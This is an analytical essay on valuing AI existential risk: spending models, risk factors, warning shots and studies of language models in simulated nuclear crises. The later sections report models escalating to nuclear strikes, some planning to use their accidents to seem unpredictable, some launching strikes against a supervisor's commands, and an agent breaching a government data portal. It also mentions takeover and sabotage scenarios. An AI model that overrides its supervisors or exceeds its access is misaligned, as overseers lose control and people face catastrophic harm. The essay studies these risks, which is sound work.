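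For the full model he assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, so the risk would fall from 1 to 0.75 percent. Future generations count for nothing. The model then recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Recommended share of GDP per year |
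|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, as large as today's population | 29.5% |

More effective spending lowers the recommended share from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because less money is needed. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions and risks of up to 2 percent. The average recommendation was 8.1 percent of GDP. The recommended share was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

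These percentages appear to be much too high for the assumptions behind them. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent is worth $25,000 per person. The model's recommended spending over the decade is nearly 1.6 years' GDP, and one year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. The spending fails an ordinary cost-benefit test even if it is measured in years of consumption, which is $56,000 per person a year.

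The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the model measures income per ten-year period. This overstates the value of safety relative to its cost by a factor of ten. Once the units match, the 15.8 percent figure applies to a 10 percent risk of extinction, and the 8.3 percent figure to a 5 percent risk. At a 1 percent risk, with his other baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend is zero.

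The budget still depends on which risk estimate one accepts. The median in the latest AI Impacts survey is 10 percent, though that figure also covers disempowerment. If it is treated as the risk of death over the next decade, the corrected model still gives a very large budget. To justify large spending using the superforecasters' estimates, one would need to believe that money reduces the risk far more effectively than Jones assumes.

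*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also arrives at a large figure, at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even using the low risk estimate it attributes to Yann LeCun. But this is the most an ideal planner would pay, forever, for certainty that AI turns out well, and no one offers that certainty.

### Does it matter that the probabilities are disputed?

Shulman and Thornley answer that their estimates need not be accurate. They ask readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit everything we know about ours. The programme passes the test if it prevents a global catastrophe in just one of them this decade.

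A programme cannot remove more risk than exists, so this helps less than it seems to. If the risk is 1.85 percent per decade, a cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of it. If the risk is only 0.2 percent, the same cut removes half. Someone who doubts the danger therefore has good reason to doubt the benefit too, except for the part that ordinary pandemics can justify.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York doubts that surveys of AI experts can supply the missing probability, because overconfidence and question wording, among other things, may bias the answers. He also raises the possibility that a government unsure which probability is right should plan for the worst plausible one. That rule could justify a much larger budget, but someone would have to decide which probabilities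 are plausible, and that would revive much of the original dispute.

### Can one price cover the death of everyone?

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks that people face separately. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that when a risk is minute, willingness to pay falls faster than the risk. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he therefore used a value of only $50,000 a life for a particle accelerator that might destroy the planet. At that value, the $4.8 trillion in the opening example falls to $17 billion. *The Black Hole Case* rejects the adjustment on the grounds that a life does not become less valuable when the threat is less probable.

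Posner's point does little to weaken the AI calculations. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is one in 1,000, which is ten times larger than the risks economists often ask about. The difficulty at this size is limited income, since someone might pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk but be unable to pay $14,200 to avoid one ten times as large.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, raises the harder problem that the loss of everyone may not equal the sum of the individual losses. As a test, she looks at US spending on asteroid protection. She estimates that about $3 billion lowered the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the American population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones.

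A small budget may mean that people care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths would suggest. But in a 2023 survey she cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense. The budget may instead be small because voters have trouble judging tiny probabilities, or because each country hopes another will pay. Her estimate also assumes that each further dollar would have bought as much protection. If it would have bought less, the implied value of a life is higher.

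Both papers allow for a lower value per life. Shulman and Thornley's programme passes a cost-benefit test at $7 million a life, and they suggest that death in a nuclear winter or a pandemic deserves a higher value than death in traffic. Jones tried values down to $5 million. Neither paper goes as low as the figure implied by asteroid spending, at which the programme would fail the test on Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation.

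### What does the money buy?

In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion, or $294 per American. With each life valued at $10 million, that spending breaks even if it lowers each American's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points, or one in 34,000.

Jones's baseline assumptions imply that $100 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.001 points, while Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions imply about 0.014 points for their broader programme. The two papers therefore fall on opposite sides of the break-even line, and neither has measured what the money would achieve. Shulman and Thornley have a good argument for optimism about the first few billion dollars, since by their estimate the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI and has left cheap opportunities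 unused. We can infer little from that argument about what the hundredth billion would achieve.

Lashkari adds that the investment is poorly defined. Many proposals for reducing AI risk would also slow AI development, delaying the medicines and higher incomes it would bring. A budget for safety research does not include the losses from that delay.

### Extinction against smaller catastrophes

Under this method, preventing extinction can be a public priority without assuming anything about future generations. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' answers implied that about one in four AI catastrophes would end in extinction. If so, extinction accounts for most of the expected deaths from AI catastrophes unless those that stop short of extinction kill more than 2.7 billion people each, on average.

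A programme's budget should depend on how much risk it can remove. A programme that cuts the chance of American extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth about $480 billion. One that cuts 2 percentage points from the chance of an attack that kills 1 percent of Americans is worth about $970 billion, so if both cost the same, the government should choose the second.

Counting only a country's own citizens also favors preventing smaller disasters. A program to prevent attacks on American hospitals mostly protects Americans, whereas 96 percent of the people protected by a program to prevent extinction live elsewhere. Other countries may wait for the United States to pay, as Chevalier observes of asteroid defense. Shulman and Thornley propose sharing the cost. On their cautious figures, a $1 trillion program that cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive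 for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition.

Permanent disempowerment fits the method worst, because a calculation based on statistical lives would value preventing it at zero if nobody died. Officials could ask citizens what they would pay to keep control of their future, but they couldn't infer that amount from the extra wages people earn for dangerous work.

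## Can a smaller AI catastrophe lead to an existential one?

A disaster can do harm beyond the deaths it causes if it leaves the survivors less able to deal with the next danger. Cost-benefit analysis misses this harm because it values a disaster by the people it kills. For example, a pandemic might kill 1 percent of humanity and also end the cooperation between governments that was keeping AI under control. In Ord's terms, that pandemic would be an existential risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the term to AI systems that could not destroy humanity by themselves, and counts as a risk factor anything that weakens people's ability to respond to an existential catastrophe. The reference entry *Existential risk factor* defines the opposite, a security factor, as something that makes such a catastrophe less likely. Ord's examples include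 strong institutions and peace between the great powers.

Ord measures a risk factor by how much existential risk would disappear without it. In a passage quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, he estimates that knowing the great powers would not go to war would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years. He puts the total risk at one in six, so great-power war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points, some 17 times the risk he assigns to nuclear war destroying humanity's potential directly. The figure is so much larger because war can make several other dangers worse, including engineered pathogens and hastily built AI.

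These numbers are judgments. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord's estimates rest on intuition and expert opinion, and that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. The objection is even stronger for risk factors, because Ord has to estimate both the risk in the actual world and the risk in an imaginary world without war, then subtract one from the other.

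### Splitting up the total risk

Ord's method leads to a simple formula:

total existential risk = direct risk + the sum of (*p* × Δ) over the smaller catastrophes

The direct risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe if none of the smaller ones happens. For each smaller catastrophe, *p* is its probability and Δ is how much it raises the later risk of an existential one.

Suppose the direct risk is 2 percent and a pandemic has a 10 percent chance of happening. The pandemic would raise the later risk from 2 to 6 percent, so Δ is 4 points. It therefore adds 0.1 × 4, or 0.4 points, bringing the total to 2.4 percent. Preventing it would remove a sixth of all existential risk, even if the pandemic could not kill everyone.

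Ord's figure of 1.7 points for great-power war corresponds to *p* × Δ. If *p*, the chance of such a war this century, were one in three, Δ would be about 5 points.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, its separate terms can't simply be added, because catastrophes can affect one another. Preventing a war, for example, might also prevent a pandemic that the war would have caused. Second, Ord points out that the threat of a disaster can be a risk factor even if the disaster never happens. Two countries that expect a war may rush dangerous weapons into service, and the formula includes the resulting danger in direct risk.

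The formula does help with a dispute that *A critique of The Precipice* describes. One person prioritizes AI because it is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe and may give no warning, while another prioritizes nuclear war because it could come soon and leave humanity weaker. The critique raises the question of how anyone could settle this without picking whichever criterion suits them. With the formula, both people can state their claims in percentage points of existential risk, although they may still disagree about Δ.

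### The 5 percent result

Programme A cuts the chance of an event that would kill 820 million people by one percentage point, and Programme B cuts the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points. If the loss of the future outweighs everything else, only the effect on existential risk matters. Programme A then reduces existential risk by 0.01 × Δ, where Δ is how much the event would raise that risk, and Programme B reduces it by 0.0005. The two reductions are equal when Δ is 0.0005 ÷ 0.01, or 5 percentage points.

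| Rise in later existential risk if A's event happens (Δ) | Existential risk that A removes | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| −2 points | −0.02 points | A increases the risk |
| 0 | 0 | B wins |
| 1 point | 0.01 points | a fifth as good |
| 5 points | 0.05 points | equal |
| 10 points | 0.10 points | twice as good |
| 25 points | 0.25 points | five times as good |

Δ is only the added risk. If the chance of an existential catastrophe would have been 10 percent without the event, the event has to raise it to more than 15 percent for A to be the better choice.

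This 5 percent matches the share of future lives that, as calculated earlier, A's event would have to remove permanently, because a 5 percent chance of losing the whole future is as bad in expectation as the certain loss of 5 percent of it. If the event permanently removed 2 percent of the future, an added existential risk of about 3 percentage points would bring the total expected loss to 5 percent.

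The break-even point is B's effect divided by A's, so it depends heavily on what each programme achieves. A would be the better choice above 1 percent if B cut the chance of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points, but only above 25 percent if B cut it by 0.25 points. Counting people alive today makes less difference, lowering the break-even point from 5 to 4.5 percent if the future holds 82 billion further lives.

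Whether Δ could be as high as 5 points depends on what could go wrong after A's event, which leaves nine-tenths of humanity alive. The one-in-four share implied by the experts in the 2022 tournament is a poor guide, because it also includes disasters that kill everyone directly.

### What could go wrong after a disaster?

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and other institutions can do to understand, monitor and stop them. They warn that the two have no common unit, and that a wider gap does not by itself mean that control has failed. The idea is still useful here because a disaster can widen the gap by speeding up AI development or weakening the people who oversee it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that control and recovery may depend on the same institutions, so losing those institutions could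 harm both.

A smaller AI catastrophe could lead to an existential one by starting a war between major powers. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a country's power grid. Its government blames a rival and retaliates before it can confirm who was responsible, and the conflict spreads. The weapons used in the war might leave too few survivors to rebuild. Each side might also deploy AI systems it did not trust, because waiting could mean defeat, and those systems might take permanent control. That could happen without a huge death toll, but only if the systems were advanced enough. If the war came before such systems were within reach, the danger would come mainly from the weapons.

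Institutions start to break down when they lose money and staff. After a severe pandemic, for example, a government collects less tax and moves its experts to more urgent work. The office that tests AI models loses staff, courts fall behind, and a company can ignore its safety obligations without being caught. A dangerous model is then more likely to go into use, and nobody can withdraw it. This argument is weakest in assuming that AI development would continue as before. Chip factories and data centers need electricity, spare parts and international trade, so a deep enough collapse would slow AI development too. The breakdown is most dangerous if regulators stop functioning while data centers keep running.

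A disaster could also start a race in which safety work is cut first. A government that has just suffered an attack may decide it needs better AI than its rivals within months, so it pays for faster development and waives some tests. Engineers then use an insufficiently tested model to help build its successor, and have less time to notice the kind of hidden sabotage that Anthropic's policy covers. Fear of falling behind can be enough to start such a race, even without a disaster. The Soviet satellite Sputnik killed nobody in October 1957, but by the following summer the United States had created both NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA.

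Finally, a leader could use an emergency to take power and keep it. The day after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, a decree suspended civil liberties in Germany, and within a month parliament had given Hitler's government the power to make laws without it. That regime lasted 12 years and fell because other countries defeated it. For a modern version to be an existential catastrophe, the leader would have to keep the emergency powers, use AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, and have no foreign rival able to intervene. If these conditions had chances of 20, 20 and 10 percent, each given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 0.4 percent. That is far below 5 percent, though all four routes together might reach it.

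These invented percentages only illustrate how quickly the probability falls as the number of steps grows. Every step would be more likely after a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity than after a smaller disaster, but I know of no evidence precise enough to place Δ above or below 5 points.

### Harms that accumulate

The four routes each begin with one identifiable disaster, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an existential catastrophe can happen without one. She calls the usual picture *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In *accumulative* risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until an event that a healthier society could have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

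Kasirzadeh uses Ord as an example of the decisive view because Ord described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. This is only partly fair, because he also mentioned a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future" in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, though he considered a sudden seizure of control more plausible.

Her worked scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In it, deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals control networks of hijacked household devices, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent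 own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents:

1. Blackouts cut off essential services for billions of people.
2. Financial markets, already unstable, crash.
3. Protests and riots spread, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communications begin to fail under the unusual conditions.
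5. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario explains well why one attack could do much more damage in a fragile society than in a healthy one. In the formula, the earlier harms raise Δ. Suppose the attack has a 10 percent chance of happening and would add 0.1 points of existential risk in a healthy society but 5 points in a fragile one. Its contribution rises from 0.01 to 0.5 points, even though the earlier harms may not have killed anyone.

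The last step is much less convincing. Kasirzadeh describes a world in chaos but does not explain why the survivors could never rebuild. She considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection helps a crisis spread, but the world recovered from COVID-19, and trade and communication also help undamaged regions rescue damaged ones. The scenario is therefore better evidence for a global catastrophe than for a permanent one. Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading, which she calls accumulative catastrophic risk.

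Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She acknowledges the complexity and proposes simulations and a network of monitoring bodies that share data, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. Until someone builds and tests such a simulation, governments can't use the hypothesis to judge how close they are to a dangerous threshold.

### Are catastrophes without loss of control just as dangerous?

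The May 2023 essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* tries to quantify this risk. It assumes that by 2070 someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most fields. It compares catastrophes in which people lose control of the AI with those in which they don't, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI made worse.

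| | Loss of control | No loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AGI catastrophes | 35% | 65% |
| Chance that such a catastrophe is unrecoverable | about 63% | about 35% |
| Resulting existential risk | 5.7% | 6.0% |

The last row also depends on the overall chance of an AGI catastrophe, which the essay puts at 26 percent. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 38 percent chance that the world population would fall by at least a tenth within a five-year period before 2100, and a 46 percent chance that AI would be the cause if this happened. Multiplying these gives about 17 percent. The essay reaches 26 percent by dividing this by 65 percent, the chance of AGI by 2070 taken from a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

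That division is valid only if every AI catastrophe by 2100 happens in a world that had AGI by 2070. The Metaculus figures are also high. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 5 percent rather than 17. With their figure, the two results fall to about 1.7 and 1.8 percent. They remain almost equal because changing the overall chance scales both equally.

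The comparison depends much more on recoverability, for which the essay uses its own point estimates. It assumes that a catastrophe without loss of control always has at least a 20 percent chance of being unrecoverable. This is four times the 5 percent at which Programme A overtakes B, so the essay assumes what an official choosing between the programmes would need to find out. If the average chance were 10 percent instead of 35, the risk without loss of control would be 1.7 percent, less than a third of the risk with loss of control.

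The definition of "unrecoverable" is also broad. It includes a dystopia with less than a 50% chance of returning to earlier levels within 1,000 years, so it could count a disaster from which humanity recovered after 1,100 years. The essay makes a reasonable case for studying AI-assisted wars and pandemics, but it is weak evidence that they carry as much existential risk as loss of control.

### Could a limited disaster make people safer?

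So far Δ has been positive, but a limited disaster might frighten governments into acting and so lower the later risk. People who work on AI safety often call such an event a warning shot. The optimists and pessimists on the 2026 forecasting panel disagreed about whether a limited disaster would have this effect.

History gives some support to the optimists. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the world close to nuclear war, and within ten months the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, countries adopted a convention that requires them to notify others of nuclear accidents.

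Other cases are less encouraging. The First World War led to the League of Nations, which failed to prevent a deadlier war two decades later. COVID-19 killed millions, but World Health Organization members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States stayed out. Even after the Cuban missile crisis, the combined American and Soviet nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show that more deaths don't reliably lead to better prevention.

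The response to the AI incidents of 2026 was also mixed, with companies changing how they handle their models more than how fast they develop them. The break-in at Hugging Face helped push OpenAI to tighten its safeguards, but the company still released Astra less than two months later, and by early November the federal bills were only proposals.

They also showed that an incident can serve as a warning without killing anyone. If people can learn much of the same lesson from harmless incidents, there is little to gain from a disaster that kills millions.

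### Which effect is larger?

The benefit of a warning is the remaining risk multiplied by the chance that people respond usefully and by the share of that risk their response would remove. For example, a disaster might have a 40 percent chance of leading to reforms that would remove a quarter of the risk, while the damage it does adds 3 percentage points to the risk.

| Existential risk without the disaster | Benefit of the warning | Damage | Δ |
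|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 0.125 points | 3 points | +2.875 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 3 points | +2 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 3 points | −2 points |

Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely has little reason to expect much benefit from the warning a limited disaster might provide. But if they put the chance of extinction at about 50%, they could consistently believe that such a disaster would make humanity safer. Reforms that would have happened without the disaster don't count as a benefit.

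Turning down Programme A would be reckless even in the last row. The programme would save 8.2 million lives in expectation, while the supposed benefit of letting the event happen depends on three guesses. A modest error in any of them could reverse the result. Governments can also look for less harmful ways to get the same warning, such as publishing investigations of near misses.

The warning effect would dominate only if governments could still act after the disaster and people agreed that AI had caused it. Useful safeguards would also have to be available, and they would have to reduce a danger similar to the later one. For example, an attack with an engineered virus might lead to better screening of DNA orders but do nothing about AI systems that deceive their developers.

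The damage would outweigh the disaster's other effects if the disaster set major powers against each other, disabled the institutions that oversee AI, or gave someone emergency powers they never gave up. This damage would matter most if dangerous AI arrived before those institutions recovered. A ten-year recovery is much more worrying if dangerous AI is three years away than if it is thirty.

A catastrophe's net effect on later risk depends partly on its size. An incident that injures a few people can attract attention without weakening any government, so it could well reduce later risk on net. An event that killed 820 million people would probably overwhelm many of the institutions that would have to learn from it, which makes a positive Δ much more likely, though not necessarily one above 5 points.

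## What do simulated crises show about AI and military escalation?

A smaller AI catastrophe could lead to an existential one through war between major powers. Researchers have tried to study this risk by having language models run imaginary countries in a crisis and recording how often the models choose force. In one set of games, the models crossed the nuclear threshold 95 percent of the time, but in a much larger test, models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers.

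### How could AI make a large war more likely?

AI can shorten the time between a warning and a response. In May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. The market soon recovered. Two automated defense systems could trigger each other in the same way, but a missile strike could not be reversed as the market's losses were.

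False warnings are an older danger. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. AI could check far more data than he could, but it would also make far more assessments. A system that checks for an attack once a minute and wrongly reports one in every million checks would raise a false alarm about every two years. Someone would need enough time and confidence to overrule it on each occasion.

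A cyberattack on a command system can look like the start of a war. A government that loses contact with its nuclear forces may fear it has to use them before it loses them altogether, even if the intruder was only spying. The intruder might not be working for a state. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that, besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

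Fear of a rival's lead in military AI can cause a war even if no AI system malfunctions. Suppose a government thinks it has an even chance of winning a war today but only a one-in-five chance once its rival has better military AI. Fighting now may then look prudent, even if both sides would prefer lasting peace.

Finally, leaders may take advice from models that favor force. The experiments mostly test this danger, so they provide little evidence about the other four.

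### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models. In each simulation, one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Each simulation started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated early on, and most produced rare outbreaks of violence or nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, describe these escalations as sudden and without a reliable pattern.

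*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The level of aggression depended on which model the researchers used and whether they had it write out a discussion between the players or just state a decision. The models also failed to reflect the backgrounds and preferences of the players they were imitating.

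Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones are just as sensitive to the set-up.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, simulated a more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

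The models chose from 30 options. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The rest ranged from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a value between −95 and 1,000, with a limited nuclear strike at 450, but the models saw only the options' descriptions.

At least one side reached 450 or more in 20 of the 21 games, which is where the 95 percent figure comes from. In 16 games, or 76 percent, at least one side threatened the other's cities or went further. The 95 percent figure slightly overstates nuclear use, because threats against cities score 850 or 950 and so count as "use" even if nobody has fired a weapon. Payne mentions three such threats that came before any nuclear strike, so nuclear weapons were probably used in at least 17 games.

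| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Games at 450 or more | Games at 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 86% | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 79% | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 64% | 2, both through accidents |

The accidents came from a rule that gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of rising by one to three steps. Accidents could only make an action more extreme. At a 10 percent chance per action, a player that takes ten nuclear-level actions has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes this rule and how Payne interpreted it.

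Deadlines made a large difference only to GPT-5.2. It reached the level of a nuclear strike in one of six games without a deadline, and in all eight games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. A safety test without deadlines would have made it look like the most cautious of the three models. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered" to prevent the destruction of their government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

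No model chose any of the eight concessions, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. The scoring may explain much of this. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. A player that made concessions while its opponent attacked was therefore likely to lose territory.

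### Why do other tests find so much less nuclear use?

Jensen and colleagues tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a named country and chose among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The models chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

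Part of the difference from Payne's result comes from counting games that include nuclear use instead of individual answers. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn, so the models had about 31 chances per game to use a nuclear weapon. If each decision independently had only a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. The rest probably comes from the scoring, the stories and an opponent that fights back.

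In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, Dustin League and William Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report a more specific possible cause of escalation. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players could propose any move and set their own goals. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. This is suggestive, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't tell whether the lack of assigned goals or the free choice of moves kept the earlier games calm.

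Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to the texts they learn from. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. The training texts and an instruction to win could both explain the escalation, since a model told to win may fall back on those texts' ideas about winning.

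League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing only the goals and the way it chooses moves. If the goals turn out to cause the escalation, that would be only partly reassuring, because real governments have goals in a crisis, and a model that escalates whenever it is given one would be a poor adviser.

Small changes to the question also affect the models' answers. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this may reflect the countries' real doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate for DeepSeek's model by 8.3 percentage points, but had no significant effect on five of the eight models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend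 Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game about a fictional resource. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models in that study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

The evidence from these games can't establish that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. None of the games shows how a human leader would behave. A model that picks a nuclear strike in a game produces text and loses nothing. Human players don't face real bombs either, and League and Dawson note that games make people too eager to act, so a fair comparison would put people through the same games. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues did this. Lamparth and colleagues used human experts, but their crisis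 had no nuclear options.

### Does it matter if no model can launch a weapon?

There is no public evidence that any state has given an AI model authority to launch nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not North Korea or Israel) have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments are a strong reason not to treat Payne's games as a forecast of machines starting a nuclear war.

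Promises of human control are a weaker answer to the worry about AI advice. In a crisis, planners usually prepare several courses of action for a leader to compare. Suppose a model drafts three options for a president and leaves out the safest one, a limited withdrawal. The president still makes the decision, so every promise of human control is kept, but the president makes it without being shown the safest option.

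The advice may also be unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and on escalation questions all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. On 24 percent of these questions, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

These experiments don't measure whether officials would follow such advice. Experienced staff might discard it, or might trust it too much because it arrives quickly and is confidently worded. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recommends using wargames to study how AI decision support could change nuclear crises. An earlier American wargame, Proud Prophet, played in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

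Formal limits on a model's authority also help only if the model obeys them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment with 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands. That is a good reason to keep such systems physically disconnected from weapons as well as to forbid them to fire.

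### The US-China incident channel

In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Taken literally, this goes further than a promise that a human will make the final decision, because command and control can include the systems that process warnings. The agreement was a surprise, because at talks in Switzerland earlier that year Chinese officials had dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

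In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". InfoCom's Greek article *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the two governments had not settled when the channel would start or which incidents it would cover.

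Progress since then has been modest. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

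The technology consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

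A working channel would help most with accidents and mistaken blame. In Payne's games, only the player that had an accident knew it was one. A government in that position could use the channel to explain, but its rival would have to believe it. Some of Payne's models planned to use their own accidents to look dangerously unpredictable, and a real government might suspect the same trick. The channel would help much less with bad advice from a model that is working normally, or with fear of a rival's lead.

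### Is escalation a priority in its own right?

The strongest argument for making it one is the size of the possible disaster. If AI raised the yearly chance of a war that kills 820 million people by just 0.01 percentage points, it would add 82,000 expected deaths a year. The experiments can't show whether the true increase is ten times larger or close to zero. Payne's 95 percent comes from particular models playing under particular rules, so it shouldn't be used as a probability for anything outside the game.

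California's SB 53 excludes lawful military activity by the federal government, and OpenAI's three main categories of danger don't include bad advice in a military crisis. A company could follow both and never test whether its model becomes more aggressive when a general gives it a deadline. The experiments are good enough to justify that test before any defense ministry relies on a model, because the test costs little and GPT-5.2's behavior changed a lot between conditions.

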